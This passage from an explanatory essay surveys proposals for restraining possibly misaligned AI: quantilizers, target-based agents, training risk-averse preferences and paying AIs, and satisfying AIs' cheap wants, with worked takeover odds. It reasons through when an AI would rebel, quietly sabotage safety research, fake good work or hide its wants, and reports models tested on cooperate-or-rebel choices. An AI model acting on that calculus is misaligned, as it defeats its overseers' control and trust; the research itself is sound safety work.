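The final column rises and then falls, much like the true reward in Gao's experiments. The best value of q in this example is about 0.14, but designers could calculate it only if they knew how harmful the worst plan was.

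A quantilizer's guarantee is stronger than a KL penalty's. In Kwa's example, a policy made an extreme error ten million times as likely while moving only 0.15 nats from its starting point. A quantilizer that moved the same distance could make no action more than 16 per cent more likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because taking the best of ten answers makes no answer more than ten times as likely.

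A quantilizer is also unlikely to hand its work to a maximiser if people rarely do so. But MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the starting distribution and works poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a harmful scheme takes six steps, and a person who had completed the earlier steps would take the next one time in ten. A person would then complete the scheme one time in a million. If each step has the highest expected utility of the actions available at that point, a 0.1-quantilizer will always take it, and so will always complete the scheme. Choosing once among complete six-step plans restores the guarantee, but requires the agent to plan everything in advance.

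Quantilizers are also a poor fit for work that people can't do. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it. It could then cause up to a billion times as much expected harm as a person doing the same task.

### Aiming for a target

An aspiration-based agent aims for a particular level of success and counts overshooting as a miss. For example, designers might ask for an expected total of 100 paperclips. If one plan would produce 60 on average and another 140, the agent can meet the target by tossing a coin to choose between them.

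An agent whose target is an average can tolerate some uncertainty, provided its errors in each direction balance out, so it has one less reason to recount the paperclips endlessly.

However, a dangerous plan can meet the target. The agent could take over a factory, disable its alarms and make exactly 100 paperclips. Designers therefore need another criterion for choosing among the plans that meet the target, such as a preference for the one that changes least. Specifying that criterion correctly raises the original proxy problem again, although a mild target at least leaves many harmless plans to choose from.

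### Preferring a modest payment

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought in June 2026, propose limiting AIs that turn out to have the wrong goals by training AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them to cooperate. A misaligned AI could spend its pay on its own goals, such as making paperclips, subject to some vetting. It would lose the pay if developers caught it rebelling.

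Their ideal is constant absolute risk aversion, which economists abbreviate to CARA. An agent with wealth w has utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Of the three curves compared at the start, this is the one with a ceiling. A larger α means stronger risk aversion. With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1.

Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and failure would leave it with nothing. Rebellion is then worth about 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it the x dollars they have promised. It prefers to cooperate if:

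0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill give the figure as about $394. In general, if the chance of payment is q and the chance of a successful takeover is p, the payment must exceed:

(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))

If the AI were 90 per cent sure of being paid, $81 would be enough, but no amount would be enough if it thought payment was no more likely than a successful takeover.

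The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, partly to allow for error and partly because AIs may deserve it.

### How much risk aversion is enough

The proposal works over a wide range of values of α. If α were 0.000001, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the payment in the example would rise to about $3.9 million, which could still be a low price for a superintelligence's work.

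Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09. But if α is above about 0.07, the AI prefers to steal, because $10 gives it more than half the utility it could get from any amount of money.

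One advantage of this curve is that an agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. Adding $1 million to every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same number, so the ranking of options stays the same. Trainers therefore don't need to know how much an AI already has or expects to receive, and the AI doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer.

However, the curve limits only the value of gains, not of losses. Relative to its present wealth, the AI in the example assigns a utility of just under 1 to gaining $1,000 and about −22,000 to losing $1,000. It would pay $540 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Such aversion could be dangerous in an AI that stands to lose something other than its own money. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare, which might try to wipe out humanity to guard against a tiny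 risk of an even worse fate. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained aim of maximising welfare, and think it fits better with AIs that mainly follow instructions.

Another objection is that an intelligent AI would eventually abandon such odd preferences. It is hard to imagine a thoughtful person choosing a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preferences are consistent, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades. If the AI rejects a gamble once, it also rejects any number of independent repetitions. That seems right, but it shows only that the AI would not need to change its preferences to be consistent or avoid exploitation, and it assumes that training instilled those preferences.

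### From $100 to the universe

Developers can't train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, but they can offer it small gambles, such as a choice between $4 for sure and a coin toss for $10, and reward the choice that fits the utility curve. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest paying AIs during ordinary reinforcement learning, with payments set so that utility rises linearly with reward. For example, an AI might receive $29 for a reward of 0.5 and $69 for a reward of 1, because the second payment is worth twice as much to it as the first.

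The argument that wants add up shows why success on small gambles may not be enough. Suppose training leaves an AI with the intended utility curve, which never exceeds 1, plus a leftover want that adds a trillionth of a unit of utility per dollar. The leftover want would change the value of a $100 prize by one part in many billions, too little for any test to detect. But it would add 1,000 to the utility of a $10¹⁵ prize, so the AI would gamble on even a small chance of getting it.

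*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the training carries over. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then asked it to choose between options with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. One option stood for cooperation and another for rebellion.

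| Training method | Rate of choosing to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | about 70% |

Similar effects appeared in smaller and larger models and in two other model families. These are large improvements, but Zhang and colleagues say the behaviour isn't yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If a model cooperated 70 per cent of the time and its choices were independent, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of passing up ten consecutive opportunities to rebel.

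The highest-stakes questions are also easier than they look. Once every prize is worth thousands of dollars, the curve is so flat that the size of the prize hardly matters, and a model can usually answer correctly by choosing the option less likely to end badly. A model could learn that shortcut without learning the curve, so tests for excessive caution are just as important.

### Training a character

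In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote a short set of first-person statements, called a constitution, one of which begins "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution also specifies the curve with α = 0.01, at which a coin toss for $100 is worth about $38. An agent with this curve should therefore take a sure $40 over the coin toss, but a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

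The teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student had no constitution in its prompt and learned to give answers to which the teacher assigned high probability. The training questions were open-ended decisions about subjects such as personal finance and charity, and included none of the numbered gambles from Zhang's benchmark.

The researchers trained students with 12 versions of the constitution on each of four models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They then changed the format of the questions. Some made the decision part of a larger task or required the model to act through a software tool. Others replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget as it wished.

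On these questions, the best students on the two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average. Models trained with Zhang's methods did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. When there was no menu of options, they often answered as though there were one and put their whole budget on the gamble. This suggests that they had partly learned a format.

On the Gemma models, Zhang's methods did as well as this method or better, which is odd because Gemma learned the character much more readily than Qwen did in the original format. The Qwen figures also slightly overstate the method's performance, since they come from the best of 12 students and each test had only 64 to 70 questions.

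One Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. It had apparently learned to avoid risk in general, which is the fault that leads an AI to steal $10. It was more effective to describe what kind of agent the model is than to give it procedures, and adding worked examples usually made it less likely to cooperate.

The training also had a side effect: all four models became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a larger, later one. This matters for deals because Thornley and MacAskill would defer some payments, as nobody can yet tell whether an AI's alignment research is any good. If the AI had to wait five years, the $393 payment in the example would rise to $633 at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, but to about $3,000 at 50 per cent. Such impatience would make deals more expensive without ruling them out.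 Other traits, including the desire for power, changed less, and the models' general ability barely changed. Dhoot and colleagues still warn against relying on the training before researchers understand such side effects.

All these tests asked models what they would choose in imaginary situations. No one knows whether a model would behave the same way when it could really keep the resources.

### Giving AIs the cheap things they want

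Alex Mallen of Redwood Research suggests leaving an AI's wants as they are and satisfying those that take little to satisfy. He compares them to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but good people get hungry too, and most societies make it possible to eat without breaking the rules. Similarly, an AI that wants a high score may cheat to get one, although its developers could give it one at almost no expense. They could even calculate a training update from that score and never use the updated model.

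They would first have to find out what the AI wants. Mallen proposes the following method:

1. Choose a task like those the AI will do in normal use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for an AI that developers catch misbehaving, such as an average score.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If it chooses the gamble and loses, it gets the neutral outcome.
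4. Adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent.
5. Repeat this with other tasks, then give the AI the right payment for each task unless it appears to be undermining its developers' control.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the best thing that takes few resources to provide is worth 1, the guaranteed reward is worth 0.99. An AI that is 95 per cent sure of getting the reward values cooperation at about 0.94. Based only on its wants that take few resources to satisfy, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 94 per cent.

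Mallen tried the method informally on Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal. The model could have $50 donated to a charity, plus $5 for good work, or take a 90 per cent chance of getting something cheap that it wanted more. It said it didn't think it had preferences of this kind. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused to choose.

The model may have been telling the truth. But a model might also hide a desire for high scores because it expects people to disapprove, and a summary of this model's reasoning included a denial that it secretly wanted a number to go up. Two conversations aren't enough to tell which is true. The full method is meant to rely on choices with real consequences over many tasks, which should reveal more than asking a model about itself.

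### What remains after the cheap wants

Mallen illustrates the earlier worry that an AI might rebel even after its easily met wants are satisfied. In the example, 90 per cent of the AI's motivation is for things that are easy to provide, and 10 per cent is for ambitious goals its developers would oppose. Once it has the easy things, nearly everything it still has to gain comes from the ambitious goals.

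How much this matters depends on the risk of getting caught. Suppose easily satisfied wants contribute up to 0.9 to the AI's total value and the ambition contributes up to 0.1. If neither is satisfied, the AI has nothing to lose and would rebel at any chance of success. Once its easily satisfied wants are met, it has 0.9 to lose and would need a 90 per cent chance of success, like the cautious AI described earlier.

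Quiet sabotage, however, could be worthwhile for the AI. If spoiling some safety research improved the prospects of its ambition by a fifth, the AI would gain 0.02. With a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, it would expect to lose only 0.009. An AI that was still working for a high score might have done the research properly to earn it.

The effect could also go the other way. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less reliable if there is a spilled bag of food out of sight. Similarly, when developers can't check an AI's work, the AI may be able to earn a high score with work that only looks good. If its other motives are mostly helpful, giving it the score in advance could let it concentrate on the task. Mallen thinks this is the strongest case for the proposal, particularly for safety research by AIs that are not yet powerful enough to take over.

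A satisfied AI might also become lazy. If the prospect of a high score keeps it working after its code has failed a test ten times, it may give up sooner once it is satisfied. Developers could train it to try harder, but that might teach it to want more than they are giving it, much as the rats with long access to cocaine needed more and more.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer to offer money or computing time, because an AI that cares about its score may also care about other things, such as paperclips. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so a risk-averse AI should want them whatever its goals are. Developers could combine the two proposals, using easily provided rewards for the goals they know about and modest amounts of money or computing time for those they don't.

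### When the AI expects to win

Making an AI risk-averse and satisfying those of its wants that require few resources both give it something to lose, so they deter it least from rebelling when it is nearly certain to succeed. For an AI that would have nothing after a failed rebellion, the table uses the curve with α = 0.01 to show the chance of success above which it would rebel.

| AI's confidence that people will pay | Payment of $100 | Payment of $400 | Payment of $800 | Any payment, however large |
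|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 32% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 95% | 60% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 63% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Beyond a few hundred dollars, more money makes almost no difference, and the limiting factor is how much the AI trusts its developers. Thornley and MacAskill think developers could earn that trust by keeping their promises over a long period and setting up legal trusts to pay AIs. But developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so it has some reason to doubt any evidence that they have paid.

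A ceiling on reward also gives an agent no reason to refuse a gain that carries no risk or other downside. A quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on how likely the AI is to win, but it holds only while the AI keeps following the quantilizing rule. The guarantee also weakens as designers lower q to get better results.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments may not restrain extremely powerful AIs, and Mallen says the same about satisfying wants that require few resources. They hope to use the period before AIs become that powerful. A less powerful AI, or the same AI earlier in its training, might suspect that an opportunity to escape was a test, so developers could pay it to reveal its real goals, report security flaws or help align its successors.

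This plan depends on the AI judging its own chances of success reasonably well. An AI that had a 50 per cent chance but believed it had 99 per cent would turn down almost any deal. Mallen thinks overconfidence may be common, because current models often confidently attempt tasks that they can't reliably finish.
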